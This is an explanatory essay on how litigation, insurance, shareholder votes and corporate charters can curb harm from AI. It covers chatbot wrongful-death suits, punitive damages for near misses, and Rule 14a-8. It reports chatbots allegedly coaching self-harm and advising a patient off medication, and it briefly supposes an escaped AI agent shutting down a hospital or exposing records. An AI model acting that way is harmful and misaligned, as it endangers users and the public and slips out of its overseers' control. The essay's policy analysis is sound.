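The first major test involved Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide after conversations with one of them, and his mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. Bosman, Park and Robinson, in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, link the ruling to courts' growing willingness to treat AI as a product when a claim concerns an app's design and not the ideas expressed in it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by lawyers from the defense side, says it is still unsettled whether AI is a product.

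The judge also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group on the plaintiffs' side, describes the ruling more strongly, as a finding that the output is not protected speech. No higher court reviewed the point. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this and several other families' cases, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability, according to Fortune (2026). The families may have received a great deal, but because the amount is secret, other companies cannot use it to estimate what an unsafe chatbot could cost them.

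Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). In California a jury can reduce an award by the claimant's share of the fault, so this defense could lower the damages even if it did not defeat the claim.

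Many similar suits followed. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them so one judge could handle their common questions (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). Five of the eight cases in the original request for coordination concerned deaths, and two concerned minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge in July to expect 50 or more, and that the litigation could last years.

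The main rulings in the OpenAI cases have been about procedure rather than fault. In April, for example, a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had argued that the suit was too similar to a state case over the mother's death. The federal case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the suicide, while the state case is about whether it contributed to the killing (Daily Journal, 2026).

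Causation is likely to be the hardest question at trial. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her medication. Her parents allege in their complaint that the level of the drug in her body was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. But the medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also kill patients who take their medicine. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) notes that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death.

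Her parents have a good argument that a safer design was possible. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, users cannot override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice is less binding (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). A jury could infer that the company knew how to set a firm limit. The jury could also decide that a ban on medication advice would harm the many people who use such advice sensibly.

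The social media cases are the nearest thing to a completed trial over harm from AI. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor, and the judge upheld the verdict on 9 June 2026. The companies had argued that they were protected by the First Amendment and by Section 230, a federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The judge held that the jury could blame the platforms' design regardless of their content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). Meta expects to win on appeal. Section 230 may protect a chatbot company even less, because the company's own model writes the answers. But a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its words than endless scrolling is from the videos.

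Companies changed their products after the suits began. Claims Journal (2025) reports that, following the Raine complaint, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager might be in distress. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model in many of the complaints, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan's estimated death. The timing suggests that litigation helped bring about these changes, but legislators, regulators and the press were also putting pressure on the companies, and OpenAI had newer models to offer.

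No court ordered these changes, so the companies could reverse them. Some plaintiffs want courts to order changes as well as award damages. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a 34-year-old Californian asks for both, including safeguards for other users. Such an order might matter more than the money. If OpenAI paid an average of $10 million in each of the 33 coordinated cases, the $330 million total would be about 0.7% of $50 billion in annual revenue.

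### Why ordinary liability fits catastrophe badly

A company cannot pay more than it has. If *p* is the probability of a disaster, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets, the most it can expect to pay is

*p* × the smaller of *H* and *A*

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the danger would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the company more than it saved in liability. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it couldn't pay the full damages a court might award.

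The largest AI companies are worth far more than $100 billion, and Anthropic's listing valued it at roughly $1.7 trillion. But a company whose model had just caused a trillion dollars in harm might be unable to pay for all of it. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, and investors would expect little profit from that company. Its buildings, chips and cash would be worth much less than its shares had been.

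Tracing the cause would also be difficult. If a terrorist released an engineered virus, investigators might never learn whether the terrorist had used an AI model, or which one. The terrorist might have used several models for different parts of the plan. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court let a woman seek damages from the makers of a harmful drug in proportion to their market shares because she could not identify whose pills her mother had taken. The pills were essentially identical, whereas AI models differ in the information they can provide and the requests they refuse, so it would be unfair to hold a careful developer responsible for a careless one's share. In the chatbot suits, by contrast, the conversations are often available and show which model produced each response.

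The claim also comes too late to prevent harm, because negligence law compensates people for injuries, not for having been in danger. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that those whose files the bureau had not sent to anyone could not sue for damages in federal court over the risk that it would.

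A court can sometimes act before an injury. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account blocked after his former girlfriend said he would use it to plan violence against her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The order placed almost no burden on OpenAI, which had already suspended the account, and the woman could name both the danger and the person who posed it. Someone who feared a future pandemic could name neither, and would need an order stopping a model's release, which would be a heavy burden on the company.

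### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way around some of these problems in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the victims can sue and the company can afford to pay them. Weil would let the court add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' loss, to cover the expected cost of the catastrophe, since nobody could collect for the catastrophe itself.

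In the example above, the company would not have to pay for $9 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the same carelessness will first cause a $50 million accident. Punitive damages of $90 billion for that accident would restore the missing incentive, since 10% of $90 billion is $9 billion. The company would then have a financial reason to spend $2 billion on the safeguard. The main attraction of the idea is that officials would not have to choose the safeguard, since the company usually knows best how to make its own model safer.

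US law currently allows punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar in most cases, a condition that Weil would drop for these cases. Legislators could drop it, but they could not remove the constitutional limits on the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be valid. A punitive award of $90 billion on top of $50 million in compensation has a ratio of 1,800, and a ratio of nine would allow only $450 million. Supporters of Weil's proposal can cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), which upheld an award 526 times the actual loss partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people.

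Another objection is that a jury would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. If it put the danger at 0.1% instead of 1%, the right award would fall from $90 billion to $9 billion. Defenders can answer that a regulator deciding whether to block a model faces the same uncertainty, and that ordinary liability in effect sets the uncollectible part of the risk at zero. That answer is a persuasive defense of the principle, but a less persuasive case for letting a jury set the amount after a few weeks of testimony.

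The proposal also depends on a warning accident happening first, and some catastrophes might come without one. If the chance of a warning accident were 5%, the award would have to be $180 billion, which is more than the company is worth, so the company again could not pay in full. Huge awards would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal would work best alongside a broad duty to report incidents.

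### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance can make a company pay for the risk of an accident through a yearly premium, whether or not an accident happens. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Suppose it charges a developer $200 million a year, or $120 million if the developer tests dangerous models on isolated computers. If isolation costs $50 million, the developer saves $30 million. The insurer can also inspect the company, refuse to cover it, or require it to pay the first part of any loss.

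Insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm. This effect is called moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer does enough to prevent it to outweigh the moral hazard. In some industries, insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. In others, they have cut prices to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply only on paper and hide information.

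Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes and least with small, frequent product failures, which the market already gives companies a reason to prevent. A company may lose customers if its chatbot gives them bad tax advice, but it loses few if an escaped agent shuts down a hospital that never bought the product. Optimistic founders are also most likely to underestimate accidents that are rare, enormous and harmful to outsiders.

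Trout does not expect such a market to appear on its own, and recommends that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks. A single specialized insurer would cover them, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. In a mutual, each company would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a financial reason to object to their careless practices. Trout would not let a company meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that the company owns and that covers no one else, because the company would still bear the risk.

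A mutual owned by the AI companies might also set lenient standards for all its members, especially if strict ones would delay their products. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and could benefit from such a requirement, but discloses this and says the company did not fund the research.

Insurers cannot replace a regulator for the worst disasters. Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of this kind of coverage. If the $100 billion company had that much, victims of the $1 trillion disaster could recover $120 billion, or 12% of their losses. Trout finds that the biggest developers could mostly cover losses up to about that limit themselves, so the case for insuring them depends more on the insurer's inspections than on its money.

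Those inspections depend on reliable information. Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers, like investors and users, need independent auditors to confirm that promised safeguards exist. They also suggest that governments buying AI should require frontier companies to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

### What insurers cover now

Few insurance policies mention AI. According to Trout, brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false information and copyright violations, because the policies do not exclude them. When the wording is unclear, courts tend to favor the policyholder.

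Insurers have begun to add exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy language that many US insurers use, planned new exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in late 2025. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) included a headline that described interest in AI exclusions as growing. Insurers might be nervous about cases like the one in the article, in which a court had just refused to dismiss a claim that Google's AI made false statements about someone. If exclusions spread, small companies could face claims that would bankrupt them, and insurers would have less reason to inspect companies' AI.

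Catastrophes are largely uninsured already. Trout thinks it almost certain that current policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also cap the payout for a single mistake. If one error leads to 50 lawsuits under a policy with a $5 million limit per claim, the insurer may owe only $5 million for all of them combined.

### Easier proof in Europe and fixed damages in America

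The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to prove a claim. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, a point American courts are still debating. An injured person does not have to prove carelessness and can claim for medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury.

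The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or its causal role if the claimant shows that it is likely, though the company may try to rebut the presumption. This could decide a case like Wan's. A company can still escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has removed that defense. AI developers will probably use this defense, because they often discover their models' abilities only after training.

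American class actions with statutory damages make it easier to recover money. In a class action, a few people sue for everyone in the same position. Statutory damages are sums fixed by law, so nobody has to prove the size of their loss. These sums can add up to a large total, as in Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, which the law firm Edelson PC (2026) calls the first class-wide resolution against an AI company. That case was about books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries rather than about safety, and the judge had already ruled that training AI on books could be lawful.

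US copyright law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Anthropic's settlement covered roughly 480,000 books at about $3,100 each. Losing at trial would have cost it between $360 million and $72 billion. Even a 3% chance of the maximum has an expected cost of more than $2 billion, so Anthropic had good reason to settle.

Legislators could use the same method for safety. If a statute set damages of $1,000 for each person whose records an escaped agent exposed, a breach of a million people's records would bring $1 billion in damages. California's Companion Chatbot Law already lets an injured person claim at least $1,000 per violation. The parents of a 13-year-old girl used the law in November when they sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot helped her plan to kill herself (Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*).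 She did not attempt suicide, and Google says it has built crisis protections into its AI search features.

Class actions work best when everyone in the class was wronged in the same way. Anthropic had copied each listed book in much the same way, but each person's history with a chatbot is different, which is one reason the San Francisco court is coordinating separate cases. Claims over data collection are better suited to a class action. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe a proposed class action from October over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

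Fixed sums can also punish a small mistake too harshly. Illinois's biometric privacy law allows $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action under it. After the state's supreme court held that every fingerprint scan could count as a separate violation, legislators limited each person to one recovery in 2024. An AI law with fixed damages could avoid that problem by including the same limit from the start.

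## Shareholder votes

Shareholders can press a company to change its conduct before anyone gets hurt. They can put a request, called a shareholder proposal, to a vote at the annual meeting, such as a request that the company publish a report on the dangers of its AI models. A proposal usually isn't legally binding even if it passes, and the founders of several leading AI developers have enough votes to defeat one.

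### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Before its annual meeting, a listed US company sends shareholders a proxy statement describing the items on the ballot and a proxy card for voting without attending. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, requires the company to include in these documents proposals from shareholders who meet certain conditions. Under the SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, a shareholder must have held $25,000 of voting stock for at least a year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Shareholders may not pool their holdings to reach these amounts. The proposal and its supporting argument can't exceed 500 words together, and they must usually reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement.

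The company can exclude a proposal on any of 13 grounds. One is that the proposal concerns "ordinary business operations", which could cover a request to delay a particular model, since managers normally decide when to release a product. A request for a report on how directors oversee catastrophic risks would be harder to exclude. Shareholders therefore have a reason to ask for information instead of limits.

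Companies can also exclude a proposal that did badly in the past. If shareholders have voted on much the same subject in the previous five years, most recently within the previous three, the latest vote must have reached:

- 5% if they have voted on it once
- 15% if they have voted on it twice
- 25% if they have voted on it three or more times

A proposal about the data used to train AI won about 12% of the vote at Alphabet, Google's parent, and about 10% at Meta in both 2025 and 2026. Both companies can apparently leave it off the ballot in 2027, and its supporters might have to wait until 2030 to propose it again.

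Most shareholder proposals are advisory because state law gives a company's board the power to manage it. A proposal that ordered the board to act would generally be improper, so shareholders phrase nearly all proposals as requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). The main exception is a proposal to change the bylaws, the company's internal rules. But Delaware's supreme court held in *CA v. AFSCME* (2008) that bylaws should govern how a board makes decisions and not dictate the decisions themselves. A bylaw requiring the full board to vote before each frontier model release would therefore be easier to defend than one forbidding a release.

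Boards often take a majority vote seriously anyway. A study cited by the Congressional Research Service looked at proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004 and found that companies carried out more than 40% of them after 2002.

### The SEC's withdrawal

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal asked the SEC's staff whether they agreed. The staff's answer was not binding, but both sides generally treated it as final. On 17 November 2025, the staff stopped judging almost all of these requests. If a company declared that it had a reasonable basis for an exclusion, the staff would reply that they did not object, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026).

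Amazon's ballot shows the possible effect. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed that it could exclude five, the proponents withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon no longer had to persuade a neutral official that a proposal deserved exclusion. It tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting. If a third had survived, as in 2025, shareholders would have voted on two or three. Seven proposals is a small sample, however, and some may have deserved exclusion.

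Most companies did not take advantage of the change. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) reports that 398 of the season's 627 proposals (63.5%) went to a vote, compared with 60% in 2025. But submissions fell by 19%, perhaps partly because shareholders did not file proposals they expected companies to exclude.

Shareholders who objected to the exclusion of a proposal had to go to court, and six lawsuits followed. Three settled, one ended in the proponent's favor, and two ended largely in the companies' favor. When New York pension funds sued AT&T for excluding a proposal on workforce diversity data, the company soon agreed to include it. Unlike a pension fund, someone with $2,000 of stock usually can't afford such a suit.

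SEC staff stopped replying to exclusion requests altogether on 14 August 2026, and on 16 September the SEC (2026) proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. A federal appeals court upheld that authority in 1947, and A&O Shearman notes that if the rule is unlawful now, it presumably has been for much of its history.

Without the federal shareholder proposal rule (Rule 14a-8), state law and each company's own documents would decide whether a proposal gets onto the company's ballot. A 2025 Texas law already lets listed companies in the state require a proponent to hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares. Shareholders with no right to use the company's ballot would generally have to send out their own voting materials. The company could then use the proxies it had collected to vote against their proposals, except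 where a shareholder had ticked a box to prevent this, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*. The SEC's staff have also approved programs in which small investors can have their shares voted automatically with management (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026)).

*Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a set of arguments against abolishing the rule, cites an SEC estimate that abolition would save companies about $49,000 per proposal. At that average, the ten shareholder proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot cost it $490,000, or about two minutes of its profit.

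The public comment period closed on 20 November, and the rule was still in force in early December. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) predicts that the commissioners, all Republican appointees, will probably approve the change and that opponents may sue. McRitchie thinks a final vote could come before the 2027 proxy season, while A&O Shearman doubts the change will affect that season.

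### How shareholders voted in 2026

AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 7.6% in 2026, down from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024. Glass Lewis and Alphabet's vote counts give these individual results:

| What the proposal asked for | Support in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A report on how AI and data centers affect climate goals | Amazon 18.4%, Alphabet 7.4%, Meta 6.9% |
| A report on risks from the data used to train AI | Alphabet 12.3%, Meta 10.2% |
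| A report on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet 9.3% |
| AI oversight as a formal duty of the audit committee | Alphabet 3.7% |
| A report on water use and AI development | Alphabet 1.5% |
| A worker-oriented advisory council on AI | Amazon 0.001% |

The latest fall in average support is probably due more to the choice of proposals than to investors changing their minds. Support for the climate report at Amazon slipped from 20.1% to 18.4%, and support for the training data report barely changed at either company.

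Results were similar in the rest of the market. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) counted 20 AI proposals, up from 12 in 2024. None of those that had gone to a vote passed. The highest support was 26%, and the median was about 10%.

None of the proposals in the table asked a company to test a model for dangerous abilities or to delay a release, so the results are only indirect evidence of how investors would vote on proposals about catastrophic risk.

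### Alphabet's vote without the insiders' shares

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. Insiders own nearly all of Class B, which makes up 6.9% of the shares and 58.9% of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes, so they could defeat a proposal even if every other shareholder supported it.

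Alphabet does not publish results by class, but the totals in Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) make an estimate possible. It assumes that the Class B holders cast all of their votes and followed the board's advice to oppose every shareholder proposal. If *F* is the number of votes in favor, *T* the total including abstentions and *B* the number of Class B votes, then

outside support = *F* / (*T* − *B*)

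In June, *T* was 12.37 billion and *B* was 8.36 billion, which leaves 4.01 billion outside votes. A proposal to give every share one vote received 3.85 billion votes, equal to 96% of the outside votes.

| Proposal | Official support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 96% |
| Report on AI training data | 12.2% | 38% |
| Report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
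| AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 12% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 5% |

The official figure for training data is 12.2% here and 12.3% in Glass Lewis' results because Glass Lewis appears to leave out abstentions.

The estimates are upper limits, because outside support was lower if some Class B holders did not vote or voted in favor. Directors and executives own 92.2% of Class B. If none of the owners of the other 7.8% had voted, outside support would have been 82% for equal voting, still a large majority, and 32% for the training data report, still a minority.

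Alphabet's founders can therefore block a change that almost all the other voters want. But the AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes, because most outside investors also voted against them. Those investors were willing to oppose management on other matters. By the same method, only 41% of outside votes supported the executives' pay. One investment manager, Brewin Dolphin, voted for equal voting rights but against the proposed reports on climate goals and on water use and AI.

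### Why investors and the public disagree

Shareholders generally vote in proportion to the shares they own, whereas a poll counts everyone equally. The richest tenth of US households own well over 80% of household-held stock, according to Federal Reserve figures. Most small investors also leave the voting to a fund manager, who must act in their best interests and usually takes that to mean their financial returns. So a person can support mandatory safety tests in a poll while her retirement fund votes against every AI proposal.

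An investor who supports mandatory testing in a poll could reasonably vote against a shareholder proposal for testing, because the poll is about a rule for all companies and the proposal is for one company to act while its competitors carry on.

Votes also depend on the quality of the proposal. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the proponent has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Many investors also take advice from firms such as ISS. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that social proposals across the market averaged 34% support when ISS backed them and 10% when it did not. Cooley points out that the advice may not have caused this difference, since ISS and investors may favor the same well-written proposals.

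### What large index funds could do

An index fund buys shares in nearly every large company, so managers such as BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street own stakes in many competing AI developers. They could announce that they will vote against directors at any frontier developer that releases models without outside safety tests. Because the policy would apply to all the competitors, complying would not put any company at much of a disadvantage.

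Investors have used their votes to change companies before. In the early 2000s, many funds adopted standard voting policies, and pension funds campaigned against directors who ignored majority votes. Companies then became more responsive to shareholders, according to the Congressional Research Service. At Alphabet, however, BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside shareholder, has only 2.5% of the votes. Funds could embarrass a director there but could not remove one without the founders' votes.

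Index funds may have a financial reason to care about harm to the whole economy. An investor who owns the whole market bears much of the damage that one company does to others, so it can gain by restraining that company. Madison Condon's *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) makes this argument about climate change.

Suppose a fund owns $1 trillion of shares, including $50 billion in one AI developer. Releasing a model early would raise the developer's value by 2%, which is worth $1 billion to the fund. But the release has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster that cuts the value of the fund's other shares by 30%, or $285 billion. The expected loss is about $1.4 billion, so the fund should want a delay. A founder whose whole fortune is in the developer might still prefer to release the model early.

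The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If the early release also made other companies more productive and raised their value by 0.1%, the fund would gain another $950 million and should want the release after all. The calculation also leaves out deaths and injuries that do not affect share prices, so even a rational fund would want less safety than the public might.

Fund managers have little reason to do this work. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue that managers spend too little on supervising companies because their clients receive nearly all the benefit. In the first version of the example, a delay saves the fund about $425 million, but a manager who charges 0.05% a year would earn only about $210,000 a year in fees on that amount.

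The law also discourages large investors from pressing companies to change. In February 2025 the SEC's staff suggested that a large investor who pressures management might have to file more demanding ownership reports, and many index funds became more cautious, according to Zepralka and colleagues. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in coal companies to reduce coal production. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in 2025. Investors who pressed AI companies to slow development could face a similar claim, so pressing for safety tests would be less risky.

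### Which developers outsiders can vote on

Rule 14a-8 covers companies listed on a stock exchange and some large unlisted ones with many shareholders. Several leading AI developers either are not covered or have given their founders control.

| Developer | Status | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft | Listed | One per share |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, which is listed | Two founders control 52.7% |
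| Meta | Listed | Founder control, with 60.8% |
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Seven co-founders keep 50.1% on general matters |
| OpenAI | Privately held | None for the public |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | Elon Musk has long held most of SpaceX's votes |

Outside investors could realistically win a vote at Amazon or Microsoft. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, but Microsoft's shareholders could also ask Microsoft to use its influence as a major investor in OpenAI.

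At Anthropic, where an independent trust elects most of the board, new investors will also have to wait before they can file shareholder proposals. Someone who bought $25,000 of voting stock on the first day of trading could not file one under Rule 14a-8 until November 2027, probably for a vote in 2028. Someone who bought $2,000 of stock would have to wait until November 2029. Shareholders rarely target newly public companies anyway. Cooley found that companies listed since 2016 received fewer than 6% of the proposals in 2026, and none of the companies that received them had gone public after 2021.

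### Influence without a majority

A shareholder proposal can change a company even if it loses badly. In 1970, activists put two proposals to General Motors' shareholders, including one for a committee to examine the company's record on pollution and car safety. Both got less than 3% of the vote. Within months, the company appointed its first African-American director and set up board committees on its environmental and social conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service. The publicity around the campaign probably mattered more than the votes.

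Alphabet may look like a recent example. In October 2025 its board created a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee major legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The board later cited the committee when it opposed the proposal to make AI oversight a formal duty of the audit committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats that proposal as the only one of the ten that can be said to have influenced the company.

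This is doubtful because the proposal may not have existed in October. Shareholders had until about the end of December 2025 to file proposals for the 2026 meeting. The committee probably came from a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust instead. In mid-2025 Alphabet agreed to settle a suit in which pension funds accused its leaders of exposing the company to antitrust liability, and the terms included a separate board committee on risk and compliance.

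The committee could still be useful for AI safety if it gives directors earlier warning of a dangerous model. Its members could then ask for a delay, but outside shareholders have no vote that could force one.

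## Company charters and mission trustees

Founders can also write a limit into the company's charter, the document filed with a state that creates a corporation and overrides its other internal rules. A charter is harder to change than a safety policy, and it can specify who chooses the directors. But it is mainly an agreement among the people who own and run the company, so it helps the public only if someone acting for the public can enforce it.

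### What a public benefit corporation owes

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

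Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law gives directors wide discretion in balancing these interests. Any informed and disinterested decision meets their duty, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Suppose a board reads that a new model has a small chance of helping someone make a weapon, discusses the risk for an afternoon, and releases the model because it would speed up medical research. The board has probably met its duty, and it would also have done so by holding the model back.

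Under the same section, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, so a citizen cannot sue them for balancing interests badly. Shareholders can sue under section 367 if they together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% and $2 million of stock.

Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit far easier to bring. At the offer price of $83, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A 2% stake would have cost $22 billion, whereas $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. An advocacy group with a rich donor could afford the smaller stake and sell it afterwards, though it would probably have to own the shares before the company made the decision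 it objected to. The group might win a court order but not much money, because the law by default exempts directors from damages for an honest failure to balance competing interests.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that the form does little to stop a company from using its public purpose as a pretext for seeking profit. They seem right about close decisions on releasing a model, where a court would almost always defer to the board.

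### xAI gives up its benefit status

A benefit corporation can also become an ordinary one. Since 2020, Delaware has allowed this with a simple majority of the voting shares, if the board agrees and the charter doesn't require a larger one. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 but had dropped the status by May 2024. The public learned of this only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it.

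xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025 and has since merged with SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on its safety tests and published one the following month. The change of status probably did not cause the delay, since OpenAI, which a nonprofit then controlled, had released GPT-4.1 that April with no safety report. But xAI's case does show how easily a company can give up its status, since no official had to approve the change and there appears to have been no penalty.

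### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had much stronger legal powers when it dismissed Sam Altman. Its directors had no duty to increase profits, and investors could not vote them out. But Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity, all pressed for Altman's return (TIME, *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*). Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The board could legally have refused to take Altman back, but the company might then have lost almost all its staff.

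A charter binds the company but not its employees, who can take their knowledge to a competitor with a looser charter. A safety statute that covered both companies would still apply to the employees' work after they moved.

The crisis is weaker evidence about how staff would react to a decision made on safety grounds. The board accused Altman of not being consistently candid with it. In March 2024 OpenAI said that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found a breakdown of trust, not a concern about product safety. More staff might have supported the board if it had shown them evidence that a particular model was dangerous.

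### What two attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a benefit corporation that would run the business without the nonprofit's supervision. A nonprofit must use its assets for its charitable purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could therefore have challenged the plan in court, and they used that power to bargain with OpenAI.

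OpenAI made 20 concessions, by the count of Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which critics of the plan wrote. The most important terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the benefit corporation and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
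- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board, but can attend its meetings and see its papers.
- The corporation must publish a yearly report on its mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

The second term is much stricter than ordinary benefit-corporation law, because it tells directors which interest must win.

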